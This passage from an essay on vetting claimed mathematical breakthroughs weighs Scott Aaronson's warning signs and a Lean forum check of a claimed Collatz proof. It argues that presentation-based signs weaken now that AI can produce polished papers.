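Nobody has time to apply the full procedure to every new proof. In 2008, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough Is Wrong*, a list for deciding what to read. Some signs concern the argument. For example, the approach may seem to prove something much stronger and possibly false, it may conflict with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions, or its methods may look too weak for the problem. Others concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting system for mathematics) or dwelling on philosophical implications.

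Lean users apply similar filters. In *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, Sweeney (2025) asked about a claimed solution to a famous open problem. Michael Rothgang replied that the project's description looked AI-generated and that a proof of only 140 lines seemed impossible. He then tried to run the code, which is a better test than either impression.

The signs about the argument are still useful, and the one about proving too much is close to the sixth step of the procedure. The signs about presentation have become less reliable because AI can produce well-typeset papers with plausible references. They could also lead readers to reject correct work. Alpöge's proof, for example, would have failed any test for a clearly presented new idea, because he released no human-readable version. The two versions of NOC also differ in presentation, since one reads like a technical report and the other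 is full of emoticons, but both use the same main lemmas and rely on the same definition of "non-competitive". Torres reports that Aaronson himself expected the Riemann proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available.
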